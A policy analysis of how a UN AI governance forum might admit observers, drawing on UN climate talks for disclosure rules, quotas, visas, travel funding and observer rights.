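Public criticism may have some effect. Sabido (2026), in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*, credits campaigners with the fall in the EU's numbers, but Sabido is a campaigner and has an interest in that explanation. Italy went against the trend, bringing 50 fossil fuel representatives, up from 12 the year before, according to Anderson (2026), in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations*.

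A government at an AI negotiation could do the same. Even if the Global Dialogue limited companies to one constituency, a minister could put three employees of the country's largest AI developer on her country's delegation. They would sit in the consultations that observers were trying to enter, and other delegations might assume they were civil servants.

### Disclosure rules and their gaps

Since 2023 the UNFCCC has asked all participants about their employer and their relationship to whoever nominated them. For COP30 it added three measures for observers and for people attending the climate action events alongside the negotiations. They must now specify what type of organisation they come from, and they can name who paid for their participation and declare that their participation is in line with the climate treaties' goals.

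According to the UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process*, disclosure of funding is optional, and participants can opt out of all the new questions. If they do, the published list of participants shows that they declined to answer, which puts some pressure on people who care about their reputation but very little on others. The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists* made the rules sound stronger than they are by describing them as compelling people to state their funding.

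The new measures also do not cover anyone attending on a government badge. Transparency International welcomed the measures but criticised them for being voluntary. Even the older questions leave gaps. At COP31, 19 per cent of national delegates chose not to disclose their relationship to the government that nominated them, or 42 per cent if the count includes those who described themselves only as a guest.

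An AI forum could easily do better because it would write its registration form from scratch. Everyone, including ministers' guests, should have to name their employer and whoever paid for their trip before getting a badge. The forum could reasonably make an exception for people whose safety depends on secrecy, as long as they still told the secretariat. It should leave out the declaration of alignment, because governments have not agreed on what AI governance is for, and a company would sign it as readily as a charity would.

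Disclosure only tells people that a conflict of interest exists. Climate Action Network and others point out that the UNFCCC has no agreed definition of one. They want a definition and an "accountability framework" that would keep polluting interests from unduly influencing the talks as observers. The framework would also bar those interests' lobbyists from government delegations and from the teams that run each COP. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* proposes the milder rule that people with a conflict withdraw from the negotiations it affects.

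Any such rule is hard to impose because governments choose their own delegates. A UNFCCC spokesperson told The Independent that national governments have "sole authority to decide who is in their delegations", so the secretariat cannot exclude an oil executive whom France has nominated. Governments would have to agree to restrict their own choice, and those that bring the most executives have the least reason to agree.

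### Would the tobacco rule suit AI companies?

Campaigners often cite the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control as proof that governments can limit an industry's influence on policy. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law. Under guidelines that governments adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should make those meetings public. Governments should also keep the industry's employees off their delegations to the treaty's conferences. The guidelines are recommendations, so their effect depends largely on whether each government follows them.

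There is a good case for something similar in AI. The rules that governments might negotiate would require the companies that train powerful models to pay for testing, delay products or accept liability. These companies have far more money for lobbying than the people their products harm. They would also lose little by staying out of the negotiating room, because their chief executives already meet heads of government at the summits, and in New Delhi they did so on a day when civil society could not attend. Observer seats would add to the advantage they already have.

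The comparison with tobacco is weak, partly because governments share no aim for AI like that of reducing tobacco use. Another reason is that governments can know smoking causes cancer without a cigarette maker's help, but they need AI developers' help to learn how a new model behaves in internal tests, how its safeguards fail and what a proposed test would cost to run. Diplomats who wrote testing rules without this information could easily demand something useless.

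Excluding companies entirely would probably fail. AI developers could send trade associations or ask friendly governments for badges, as oil companies do. Brazil defended the business presence at COP30 by saying that the ecological transition needs everyone's involvement, and governments eager for AI investment would make the same argument for inviting developers.

An AI forum should adopt the tobacco treaty's limits on contact without excluding companies. Developers would belong to the business constituency and could answer governments' technical questions at open hearings, putting their answers in writing so that outside researchers could check them. Government delegations would not bring company employees to negotiations over wording. If a delegation needed an engineer's advice, it could hire an engineer from a university or ask the company in writing.

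This would not stop a minister from phoning a chief executive during a break, and it would not bind the AI summits, where the host decides who meets whom. But observers could at least find out what companies had told governments inside the forum, and a rights group could challenge a false claim about testing costs before governments wrote it into a text.

### Do organised groups represent the public?

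Critics of observer systems object that nobody elected the observers. A digital rights group may have 15 staff and no members, and its views on facial recognition may differ sharply from those of the people it speaks for. Sorting such groups into constituencies makes them easier to manage but no more representative. Even perfectly fair constituencies would cover only people who had joined, founded or worked for an organisation.

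Observers don't represent the public, and they should stop claiming to speak for it. They are useful because they know particular subjects well, can follow a draft for months, and can remind governments of promises made the previous year. Randomly selected members of the public would have to give up their jobs to do the same.

But governments still need a way to hear from people who belong to no organisation. A proposed Citizens' Track for AI would connect public deliberations around the world to the Global Dialogue and other AI forums. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public participation in decisions about data, and the ISWE Foundation worked on the proposal with the democracy section of the Swiss foreign ministry. More than 50 people joined a two-hour online workshop to start the project in spring 2026. The organisers planned a position paper by July, a collection of existing examples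 and a presence at the AI for Good summit, which took place in Geneva alongside the Dialogue.

They took the idea from the climate talks, where a Citizens' Track began at COP30. The track runs alongside the UNFCCC in a yearly cycle. Its designers want to measure its effect by what institutions and citizens do as a result, how much people learn, and who takes part. A related project, a global citizens' assembly on climate and food, had just finished its international sessions when the workshop took place.

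Citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lot, so that the group resembles the wider population, and give them time and expert evidence before they make recommendations. An assembly on automated welfare decisions might include a claimant, a taxpayer who worries about fraud and a caseworker who uses the software. None would need a registration certificate or a funder. Their conclusions would be better evidence of what informed members of the public want than a constituency's statement.

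Some workshop participants disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees. Others warned that without careful design and some compensation, only people with spare time and money would take part. Participants also disagreed about scale, and some thought the urge to reach ever more people copied the thinking of large technology companies. Several distrusted the UN and cited reports that it had censored critical speeches at an earlier AI for Good event.

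An assembly also depends heavily on who writes its question. If officials ask how to spread the benefits of AI, its members may never discuss whether governments should ban certain uses. The members go home when the assembly ends, so none of them will notice if a negotiator later deletes its main recommendation.

The two methods therefore work best together. An assembly could meet before each Dialogue and report on a question the constituencies helped write, and the Co-Chairs could be required to reply in their summary. Observers could then follow the recommendations through the negotiations and ask governments why they dropped any of them. A rights group could still disagree with the assembly, but it could no longer claim to have the public's support.

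## Sharing out places and meeting the costs of attending

An organisation with observer status and a constituency still needs a place at each session it wants to attend. The UNFCCC doesn't limit how many organisations it admits, but venues have limited capacity, so the secretariat sets a quota for observer participants at each session, in total and per organisation. As the number of organisations grows, each one's share of the quota shrinks. Some can't use their share because they can't afford the journey or get a visa in time.

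### How open admission makes places scarce

The clearest figures are for the mid-year sessions of the subsidiary bodies (SB) in Bonn, which have an observer quota of 2,000 places. The UNFCCC has published the numbers of organisations, nominations and registered people for six of these sessions. The last two columns are calculated from those numbers.

| Session | Organisations registered | People nominated | People registered | People per organisation | Nominations per person registered |
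|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 48 (2018) | 377 | 4,514 | 1,400 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| SB 50 (2019) | 376 | 4,746 | 1,384 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| SB 56 (2022) | 415 | 6,037 | 1,455 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| SB 58 (2023) | 649 | 8,062 | 2,193 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| SB 60 (2024) | 783 | 10,403 | 2,353 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| SB 62 (2025) | 839 | 12,149 | 2,330 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

Between 2018 and 2025 the number of organisations more than doubled, but the number of people they sent rose by only two thirds, so the average delegation shrank from 3.7 people to 2.8. The number of people nominated for each person registered rose from 3.2 to 5.2. This ratio probably exaggerates the shortage of places, because an organisation that expects two places loses little by nominating ten people.

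More than 2,000 people can register because organisations may divide one place among several people, using one-day badges. A charity in Brussels can send its finance expert by train on Tuesday and its forestry expert on Thursday, but the arrangement is of little use to a charity in Fiji because each expert would need a long flight.

More than 1,000 organisations nominated about 12,500 people for the June 2026 session, according to the UNFCCC's *Quota allocation in the Online Registration System* (2026). Dividing 2,000 places equally would have given each organisation fewer than two. If 2,000 organisations applied, each would get one place, and if 2,500 applied, at least 500 would get none. The UNFCCC warns that it could not then properly apply the treaty article that lets observers in.

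That point may not be far off. More than 4,000 organisations have observer status, and only half of them would need to apply to reach it. About 2,400 nominated people for COP30 in Belém, according to the UNFCCC's *Quota allocation* (2025). If the same organisations all applied for Bonn, about one in six would get no places.

Several negotiations usually run in parallel, but an organisation with only one place can follow only one at a time. If its delegate falls ill, it has no one at the talks.

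COPs have more room, but the amount changes with the venue. Observer organisations sent 17,863 people to COP28 in Dubai and 10,951 to COP29 in Baku a year later. For COP30, organisations nominated more than 39,000 people for a quota of 9,500 places. A group that sent four people to one COP can't assume it will get four places at the next.

### The same arithmetic for the Global Dialogue

More than 1,000 organisations other than governments attended the first Global Dialogue. The table below illustrates what a quota would mean for them, using three assumed room sizes. The last column assumes that the number of applicants grows to about 2,200, matching the growth in the number of organisations in Bonn between 2018 and 2025.

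| Places for outside organisations | If 1,000 organisations apply | If 2,200 apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, as in Bonn | Two places each | One place each for nine in ten |
| 500, in a large hall shared with governments | One place each for half of them | One place each for fewer than a quarter |
| 50, in a consultation on wording | One place for every 20 organisations | One place for every 44 |

The first Dialogue had more than 3,000 participants in total, so a shortage of places need not be a serious problem while the meeting consists of speeches and discussions, but it would be in a consultation on wording. If 1,000 organisations applied for 50 seats, even a limit of one seat each would be too high, so the organisers would have to choose people themselves or let constituencies do it. With eight constituencies, each would get about six seats.

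### Who gets the places

At COP30, most observer organisations had their headquarters in the UN's group of Western European and other states, which also includes Canada and Australia. The UNFCCC reports that the nationalities of the people they sent were quite different from that pattern.

| Region | Organisations, by headquarters | Participants, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 61% | 37% |
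| Asia-Pacific | 14% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13% | 43% |
| Africa | 11% | 7% |
| Eastern Europe | 1% | 1% |

The Western share of organisations has fallen from 70 per cent at COP21 in 2015. The latest change is partly due to the conference's location and the priority given to applicants from the host region. The Latin American and Caribbean share rose from 7 per cent at COP29 to 13 per cent at COP30 in Belém. The African share rose from 8 to 12 per cent when Egypt hosted COP27, then fell to 10 per cent the following year.

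Africans did badly on both measures in Belém. The 7 per cent includes any Africans whom Western organisations nominated, so it can't be explained by African groups working through partners in London or Geneva. The secretariat points out that nationality is a limited measure of balance because it depends on whom organisations choose to send.

Most observer organisations attend only one session, though this finding predates most of the recent growth and the share may have changed. Some may have come because the COP was nearby and got all they wanted, while others may have run out of money. The UNFCCC's figures do not separate the two groups. In either case, a quota that treats all organisations alike takes places from the few that attend regularly and know the negotiations best.

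### Visas for Bonn

People from Africa and most of Asia need a visa for a short stay in Germany, while people from Europe and most of the Americas do not. Climate Home's *Visa chaos for developing-country delegates mars Bonn climate talks* describes eight letters refusing visas to African campaigners and negotiators for the 2024 session. Officials wrote that applicants had not proved they could pay for their stay or would leave on time, or that their documents were unreliable. A young campaigner with an irregular income will find it harder to provide such proof than a ministry official will. The German foreign ministry said that UN accreditation "cannot replace the actual examination of the visa application".

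*UNFCCC SB64 opens today in Bonn* (Wagner, 2026), a column for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, reports that 223 delegates from Africa and Asia had trouble getting visas for the session. Consulates refused 25 applications, left 167 unprocessed and issued 37 visas late. These figures add up to 229, so a few people may be counted twice, for example if a consulate had not processed their application by the opening day and then issued the visa late.

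Gilliver's Euronews article, *Who gets a seat at the table?*, gives the same breakdown but dates it to 2025. The earlier date is more likely, because Wagner gives a separate figure of 298 cases for 2025 and Gilliver credits Wagner's institute with that figure. Neither Wagner nor Gilliver says who compiled the original count. The totals appear to include government delegates as well as observers, and without the number of applications, we can't calculate how often Germany refuses people.

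Visa problems continued in June 2026, when dozens of accredited African delegates, including observers and senior negotiators, missed the Bonn session after refusals or delays, according to the Alkamba Times. Climate Action Network's newsletter from the talks, *ECO 2, SB64*, reported that some applicants had waited weeks for an appointment and that others had been refused without explanation. Newswav's *Visa problems shut poorest countries out of crucial UN climate talks* reported that only two members of Yemen's government delegation reached Bonn.

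The quota's timing makes the visa problem worse. The secretariat announced the total for the June 2026 session on 31 March, ten weeks before it began. In 2025 it gave about nine weeks' notice, according to the UNFCCC's *Quota allocation in the Online Registration System* (2025). A young Asian delegate told Wagner that getting a visa takes two to three months of embassy visits and repeated appeals. A group that waits to hear whether it has a place may therefore apply too late, but applying earlier risks paying for a visa it can't use.

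Randa Khaled, of the Egyptian environmental group Greenish, was accredited and had paid €150 for her visa application, but Gilliver reported as the talks began that she would probably miss them. *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (TimesLIVE, 2025) reports that Africans paid about €60 million in 2024 for Schengen visa applications that were refused, a figure that covers all kinds of travel.

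A large organisation can often replace a colleague who cannot get a visa. Registration for the 2026 session stayed open until the day before it began, so a charity with a European office could have confirmed another nominee who needed no visa. The charity would have kept its place, but the session would have had one fewer participant from Africa or Asia.

Host governments can fix much of the difficulty with visas. According to IIED's *Paper walls*, COP hosts usually offer accredited delegates fast, free visas, but Germany has no special process for meetings in Bonn. According to Wagner, France gave COP21 participants short-stay visas when they presented their accreditation letters, without the usual supporting documents. Spain had barely four weeks' notice before COP25 but still sent instructions to all 182 of its consulates. Both countries had to follow the same Schengen rules as Germany.

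Switzerland applies those rules too, so its government could copy the French procedure for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. It would need to choose its civil society guests early enough for them to apply. Participants in the New York Dialogue a month earlier will depend on American consulates, and the UN can do little more than send supporting letters and press the United States to hurry. An AI forum should ask future hosts for a visa commitment before accepting their offers, while it still has some bargaining power.

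### Crowding at COP31

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, may have been the largest COP yet. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) counted 92,934 people registered to attend in person. After seven days, the Turkish environment ministry put registrations for the zone where governments negotiate at 102,610, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *COP31 Zirvesi'nde Mavi Bölge'ye kayıt olanların sayısı 102 bini aştı* (2026).

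More than 14,000 of the people in Carbon Brief's count were guests of the host country, compared with about 1,000 in the equivalent list for COP30 in Belém. The 14,000 guests outnumbered all the people observer organisations brought to Belém. A host can therefore fill a venue with people it chooses, whatever quota the secretariat sets for observers.

Registration figures don't show how many people attended. The UNFCCC measures attendance by counting the badges people collect, and publishes final totals after the conference. Its list for COP30 in Belém was dated 9 December, almost three weeks after the conference ended. Until the list for Antalya appears, it is too early to say whether observer organisations had more or fewer people there than in Belém.

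Some of those who did get to Antalya, observers among them, spent more than five hours getting their badges on the opening day, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Bianet's *COP31'den manzaralar* (2026), a Turkish reporter's account of the first two days, describes an hour's journey on packed trams, high food prices and a police announcement in Turkish that foreign participants struggled to understand. An observer who can afford only five nights in a hotel loses much of her trip if she spends the first day queuing.

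Türkiye also made speakers promise to respect public morals. *Turkey requires COP31 speakers to pledge compliance with ‘public morality’* (Bianet, 2026) contrasts this condition with UN rules on inclusive participation. *The Border around the Negotiating Table* (Tower, 2026) calls the paperwork around the summit a bureaucratic wall that determines who has a say in climate policy. The reports from Antalya suggest that some of the barriers come after the paperwork, such as the queue for badges, which a bigger quota would not have shortened.

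### Ways to ration places

An AI forum could share out its places in several ways. To compare them, suppose it has 500 places, 1,000 organisations apply, and their headquarters are spread across regions in the same proportions as at COP30.

| Method | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | Small organisations | Large membership bodies and groups that need several experts |
| Constituency quotas | Small constituencies, such as unions | Members of large constituencies, and newcomers unknown to the focal point |
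| Regional balance | Regions with few organisations | Western organisations |
| Rotation | Occasional visitors | Groups that follow one text for years |
| Lottery | Organisations without contacts | Anyone who has to plan ahead |
| Remote attendance | People who lack money or a visa | People with poor connections, and those who rely on private conversations |
| Travel funds | Groups that have a place but can't afford the trip | Groups that the funder does not choose |

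Equal quotas preserve any existing imbalance among organisations. If 1,000 organisations, 610 of them Western, applied for 500 places, each would be due half a place and the Western ones would together get 305. Equal quotas also favour a movement made up of many separate organisations over one that has merged into a single federation.

A dispute in Bonn in June 2026 shows why large networks dislike equal shares. Climate Action Network, which has more than 2,500 member organisations, had held daily press briefings at the talks for three decades. The UN gave it five press conference slots for the whole session, then added two after a public complaint. Its regional representatives had another five slots. A UN spokesperson told Gilliver that the adjustments gave smaller organisations, particularly from the Global South, a fair chance. Mohamed Adow of the think tank Power Shift Africa called them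 a "deliberate narrowing of civic space". Both may be right, since small groups deserve a slot and journalists who can't travel to Bonn rely on the daily briefing.

Constituency quotas can distort representation even more if every constituency gets the same number of places. Of every 1,000 non-governmental organisations in the climate talks, about 421 are environmental groups and five are trade unions. If nine constituencies shared 500 places equally among 1,000 such organisations, each constituency would get about 55. Trade unions would have 11 places each, while environmental groups would have one place for every eight groups. It would be fairer to guarantee every constituency a minimum, perhaps 20 places, and divide the rest by size.

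The climate talks use constituency quotas for smaller meetings, often allowing each constituency two representatives. The advisory board of the UNFCCC's technology centre has only six seats for nine constituencies. The secretariat changed its COP30 quota to improve the balance among regions and constituencies, but its notice to observers did not include the formula. Environmental groups had already complained about the secrecy of badge allocation that June, in Holle's *Arrangements of Intergovernmental Meetings (AIM)*. An AI forum should publish its formula, so that an organisation with one place can check why another has six.

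Regional quotas also need a floor. If five regions each received 100 places, nearly all of the 110 African organisations could attend, as could about one in six Western organisations, but the ten Eastern European organisations would have ten places each. The forum would also have to decide whether to assign people to regions by their organisation's headquarters or by their own nationality. Using headquarters would class a Geneva charity's Kenyan researcher as Western, while using nationality could let Western organisations fill most of the African places with their own African staff.

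Organisations will adapt to whichever rule the forum chooses. Over four recent sessions, the UNFCCC accepted every eligible application for a side event or exhibit that had an observer organisation from a developing country as leader or co-organiser. That is a strong preference, given nearly 5,000 applications for fewer than 1,200 events and exhibits. It also gives a Western charity a good reason to add a partner from a country such as Ghana to its application. A secretariat can't easily tell whether that partner is helping to design the event or only lending its name.

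Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, objects to equal shares and argues that people more affected by climate change and climate policy should have more opportunity to take part. Everyone on earth is affected to some degree, so a rule that includes all affected people does not help to divide scarce places. Equal treatment also ignores differences in power. Sharman concedes that affectedness is subjective and treats proportional participation as an ideal to work towards, not a formula.

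Giving priority to the groups most affected is attractive for AI but harder to apply than it is for climate change. A coastal village can cite sea-level measurements, but almost any group can argue that AI will transform its members' lives. If officials had to rank illustrators, benefit claimants and data labellers by how much AI affects them, nobody would be satisfied with the result. The forum could instead give priority by subject, for instance by reserving places for claimants' groups when governments discuss automated welfare decisions.

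Rotation would let each of the 1,000 organisations attend every second year. Governments negotiating a text over several years would then face a different group of observers each time, few of whom would remember what a minister had promised. If most organisations want to come only once, many would also skip their turn. The organisers would have to offer the unused places to others at least three months ahead, or the places would go mainly to people who need no visa.

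A lottery is cheap to run and hard to manipulate, provided that one organisation can't enter under several names. But it suits newcomers better than regulars. With 500 places, each organisation would have an even chance of getting in each year, so over three years about one in eight would get into every session and about as many would get into none. The forum could draw lots for three-year terms so that winners could follow a text from one session to the next, but half of the applicants would be shut out for three years.

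Remote attendance removes the limit on numbers, but it has not replaced travel. The UNFCCC's *List of participants* (2025) lists 9,433 people from non-governmental organisations who attended COP30 on site and 2,078 who took part only online. The online figure includes anyone who logged on even once. People who attend remotely can't catch negotiators in person between sessions, and a session in Geneva runs through the night for someone in Fiji. Online access should be free and available to every applicant, but organisers should not use it to justify cutting in-person places.

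A press pool is another way to cope with small rooms. About 20 reporters, selected for geographical balance, formed one for the Leaders' Summit in Antalya, according to Bianet's *COP31 Leaders’ Summit opens amid accreditation crisis* (2026). An AI forum could fill the 50 seats in a consultation with a similar pool of observers and require them to brief the rest of their constituency the same day, as far as confidentiality allowed. Observers should choose the pool themselves, unlike in Antalya, where UN and Turkish government media teams chose the reporters.

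A hall and a small consultation need different methods for sharing out places. For the hall, the forum might give 250 of its 500 places to constituencies, which could send people who know the texts. It could draw lots for another 150 among organisations that had not attended in the past two years, with a minimum for each region. The last 100 could go to people from poorer countries, with plane tickets and help with visas. These numbers are a starting point, and the forum should change them if places go unused. For consultations on wording, constituencies should fill all the seats.

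### Who pays for the journey

Reserved places achieve little unless somebody pays for travel. Resolution 79/325 leaves support for participants from developing countries to voluntary contributions, and some people received help to attend the first Dialogue. Governments agree to voluntary funding more easily than to a compulsory budget, but organisers can't promise a group in Manila travel money for next year if they don't know who will donate.

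The sums are modest by the standards of international meetings. Assuming an average trip costs $3,000, sending 100 people a year would cost $300,000. A handful of governments could guarantee that for three years at a time, so organisations could plan to follow a negotiation to its end.

Private organisers paid for some of the travel to the New Delhi summit. An initiative of the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance supported four dozen academics and civil society experts, mostly or entirely from outside rich countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026). The initiative also ran two days of events where they could present their work. Many would probably not have attended without this support, since neither their employers nor the host was obliged to pay.

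Private funding gives the organisers and their donors influence over who represents poorer countries. The initiative's summit programme had sponsors in tiers from platinum to bronze, and the Global Network Initiative's members include technology companies. This is no evidence that a company chose the travellers. But groups that depend on such support may hesitate to criticise a sponsor, and groups that have already criticised one may not apply.

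A common fund would reduce this problem. Governments, foundations and companies could pay into it without choosing the recipients, and constituencies could select them under published criteria. The fund should pay for visas, hotels and meals in advance, because a small charity may not be able to wait three months to be reimbursed. It should also cover the cost of failed visa applications, or applicants from the countries with the highest refusal rates will carry the most financial risk.

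Governments sometimes give civil society groups both a place and funding. Carbon Brief notes that countries such as Brazil give some of their own delegation badges to NGOs. This helps a group that got too few places under the quota, but the government can choose another group the next year if this one embarrasses it.

### What governments decided in June 2026

Governments discussed the crowding in Bonn in June 2026 but put off deciding how to reduce it. In draft UNFCCC conclusions, they asked for ways to "urgently address" the physical and logistical problems, taking account of regional balance and diversity. Views are not due until 31 March 2027 and the secretariat's options paper is not due until June 2027, so any new rule will come at least a year after the Bonn talks.

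The conclusions also remind governments to consider how Party overflow badges affect observers' participation and the price of accommodation, but they set no limit on those badges. On visas, they repeat earlier concerns and urge "the relevant authorities" to simplify the process, without naming Germany. They ask the secretariat to train newly admitted organisations and those from underrepresented regions. The secretariat previously lacked the money for extra training, and the new request again depends on available funds.

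## Setting what observers may see, say and receive

At the UN climate talks, an observer's badge carries different rights depending on the meeting. Its holder might be allowed to sit in the negotiating room or have to stay in the corridor outside. An AI forum that admitted organisations as observers would have to decide which of these rights to grant.

### Six rights a badge may carry

Suppose governments are negotiating a sentence that would restrict police use of facial recognition, and a rights group wants to keep it in the text. The group might have any of six rights, listed here from least to most influential.

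| Right | What the group could do with it |
|---|---|
| Enter the building | Talk to delegates in the corridors |
| Sit in the negotiating room | Hear which governments object to the sentence |
| Receive drafts | Notice that "restrict" has become "consider restricting" while there is time to object |
| Speak | Tell all the governments at once why the change matters |
| Submit text | Offer a compromise that a delegate can copy |
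| Get a reasoned reply | Learn why negotiators rejected the compromise, and answer them |

This order is a judgement, and timing can change it. A speech delivered after governments have agreed on the wording is less useful than a draft received a week earlier. Some rights are also of little use alone. An observer who sits in the room without the draft will hear delegates argue about the second bracket in paragraph 14 without knowing what it says.

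### Seats in the climate negotiations

Everyone with a badge can enter the conference building, and observers can hold protests there if the secretariat approves them. It approved 151 protests at COP29 and 101 at COP30, according to the UNFCCC.

Negotiating rooms are harder for observers to get into. The COP often sends a difficult subject to a contact group, a negotiating meeting that any Party can join. Decision 18/CP.4, adopted in 1998, lets the presiding officer invite observers to these groups unless a third of the Parties present object. But the chair of a contact group can close it to observers at any time, and the decision does not require the chair to give a reason.

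Governments do much of their bargaining in informal consultations, where observers have weaker rights. In 2011 governments agreed that when a subject has no contact group, at least the first and last informal meetings may be open to observers, but they kept the right to close any informal meeting. An observer may therefore hear the opening positions and the result but not the bargaining in between.

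When a meeting is open to observers, the secretariat gives each of the nine constituencies one seat, so nine people watch on behalf of about 4,000 organisations. The environmental constituency has two networks that often disagree, but they share a seat, so one has to rely on the other's notes.

Each of the convention's specialist bodies has its own rules for observers, often with a limit of two representatives per constituency. A UNFCCC comparison from about 2022 shows how much these rules differ. The Adaptation Committee, which advises on coping with the effects of climate change, normally admits observers but can limit their number to save money, or close any part of a meeting. The committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement lets observers attend unless it decides otherwise, but they can't speak or make submissions, and they receive only the provisional agenda and the meeting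 report.

Some bodies go much further and include observers in their expert or working groups. Environmental groups were full members of three expert groups on loss and damage (the harm from climate change that countries can no longer avoid), and research organisations were members of four. More recently, 48 people from seven constituencies joined working groups of the Technology Executive Committee, which advises governments on climate technology.

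Constituencies do not use every right they have. In another version of the comparison, the UNFCCC recorded that only two of the nine, the women's and youth constituencies, had so far responded to an invitation to observe its work on gender. A small organisation needs staff time to fill a seat, and if an AI forum opened 20 committees to observers at once, many of the seats would probably go unfilled.

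### Why talks move when rooms open

Governments can still bargain elsewhere when observers are allowed into a meeting. A delegate who might accept a weaker target in return for more money will hesitate to say so in front of campaigners who could publish it online within minutes. She can repeat her official position in the contact group and make the offer in private. If several delegations do this, the chair may suspend the meeting so they can talk without observers, then reopen it to present what they agreed.

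Observers and many governments are normally left out of the smallest of these meetings, which climate negotiators call "informal informals". At Copenhagen in 2009, leaders from fewer than 30 countries worked out the main political deal among themselves, and the full conference only took note of it after other governments objected to how it was made.

Observers are only one reason governments negotiate in small closed groups. Nearly 200 delegations can't edit a sentence together, so they would form these groups even if no observers came. Opening more meetings to observers will bring diminishing returns, because governments can always move to another room. A right to see each draft is harder to evade, because a small group eventually has to show its text to the governments it left out.

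### Drafts, speeches and submissions

Observers' access to drafts in the climate talks depends partly on which country presides. Brazil, which presided over COP30, worked to ensure that observers received draft conclusions and decisions in time, according to the UNFCCC. The secretariat says it encouraged Brazil to support this, which suggests that it could not send out the texts itself. Observers with good contacts can also get a draft from a friendly delegate, but this is little help to an organisation attending its first session.

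Observers made 136 interventions in plenary meetings in 2024 and 2025, or one for every 30 admitted organisations. At two minutes each, they would have taken about four and a half hours in total. If the nine constituencies had shared the time equally, each would have spoken about 15 times.

Observers' plenary statements also tend to come at the wrong time, either at the opening, before governments have shown what they will trade, or at the close, when the text is finished. Meetings before the conference may be more useful. The governments of Azerbaijan and Brazil spoke to the constituencies every month before their COPs, and Brazil invited focal points to speak in breakout sessions at the ministers' preparatory meeting. No rule requires the next host to do the same.

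Written submissions reach more people but are easy to ignore. The secretariat received 781 from observers in 2022 and 2023 and published them on its website. Delegates can use wording from them, but nobody has to respond. Observers came closest to getting a reply in a small series of meetings on climate education and public participation. They suggested speakers and questions, and the secretariat says the agendas reflected all their submissions. Only eight organisations contributed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and reflecting every submission would be much harder with a thousand.

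### The carbon-market body

Observers have unusually full access to work on Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, which created a UN carbon market. In this market, a project that cuts emissions in one country can earn credits that a buyer elsewhere may use. A Supervisory Body writes the detailed rules, such as how to calculate what a project's emissions would have been without the credits.

In 2024 and 2025, representatives of every constituency could attend and speak in all the negotiation sessions on Article 6.4. The Supervisory Body also takes input between sessions, and over the same two years it issued 30 calls for input and received 495 submissions. It webcasts its meetings to registered observers and has adopted a written procedure for outsiders to communicate with it. Sixty registered observers took part in its work.

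The body it is replacing, which supervises the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, issued 19 calls and received 56 submissions, about three per call. The new body's rules were not yet settled, so outsiders had more to gain from writing in.

The subject probably explains much of the openness. Carbon accounting is technical, and a mistake in a formula can create millions of worthless credits, so the rule-makers benefit when a forestry researcher or a project developer checks their work. Observers have less to offer when governments are deciding who pays. Openness also has a drawback here, because developers and traders stand to profit from lenient rules and can afford to answer every call for submissions. The UNFCCC counts the submissions but does not report how many changed a rule.

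The closest equivalent in AI would be a body that writes test procedures for powerful models. It could publish a draft test for comment and let outside testers point out, for example, that a developer could pass by training the model on the questions. Governments might accept this long before they allowed observers into a negotiation over which models to ban.

### What the first Global Dialogue gave

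The first Global Dialogue gave outsiders a larger role in the meeting than most observers have at a COP, but less information about what happened to their views. Governments and outsiders co-chaired the thematic sessions. According to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*, the co-chairs were to moderate the exchanges, contribute to the agenda and help keep participation balanced. Observers at the climate talks cannot do any of these things in a contact group.

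The United Nations required governments to propose a minister or someone of similar standing, and other organisations to propose a senior representative. The director of a four-person charity could therefore chair a session with a minister. The director would have some control over who spoke but none over the summary, which the Co-Chairs of the whole Dialogue wrote.

Outside organisations had less time to speak than the equal chairing suggests. On the first day, the United Nations timetable gave two hours to a plenary for governments and one hour to a plenary for governments and others. At three minutes each, an hour allows 20 speeches, and more than 1,000 outside organisations attended. Two of the thematic sessions also ran at the same time that afternoon, one on AI's wider effects on society and the other on the gap between rich and poor countries.

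In the thematic sessions, governments and others could make remarks if they had signed up beforehand. The United Nations said the discussions should produce possible priority actions for the Co-Chairs to consider in their summary, so spoken comments had at least a formal route into that summary. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* set aside 90 minutes on the second day for a plenary of ministers and other participants. There, Raman Jit Singh Chima of APC warned that governments were under pressure to leap ahead to AI before they had got digital governance right, but nobody was required to respond.

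Several civil society organisations said afterwards that they had no chance to engage. Participants at a meeting held the day after the Dialogue described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! make a similar point about governments, warning that a dialogue needs some shared understanding of the problem and can't consist of side-by-side monologues. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian Co-Chair, acknowledged complaints that there had not been room for every member state either.

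### Can anyone trace a submission?

The United Nations website has one page for all the written submissions and another for insights drawn from them, so anyone can find out what outsiders asked for. The organisers received more than 1,500 submissions, or 1,600 according to the automatic transcript of the opening ceremony in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. It is much harder to find out what the submissions achieved.

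The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission dated 30 April, is a good test because its main request was specific. It asked the Dialogue to agree on definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI too dangerous to human rights or democracy to permit. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the summary's four areas of convergence, which include neither red lines nor the prohibitions that civil society coalitions requested after the session.

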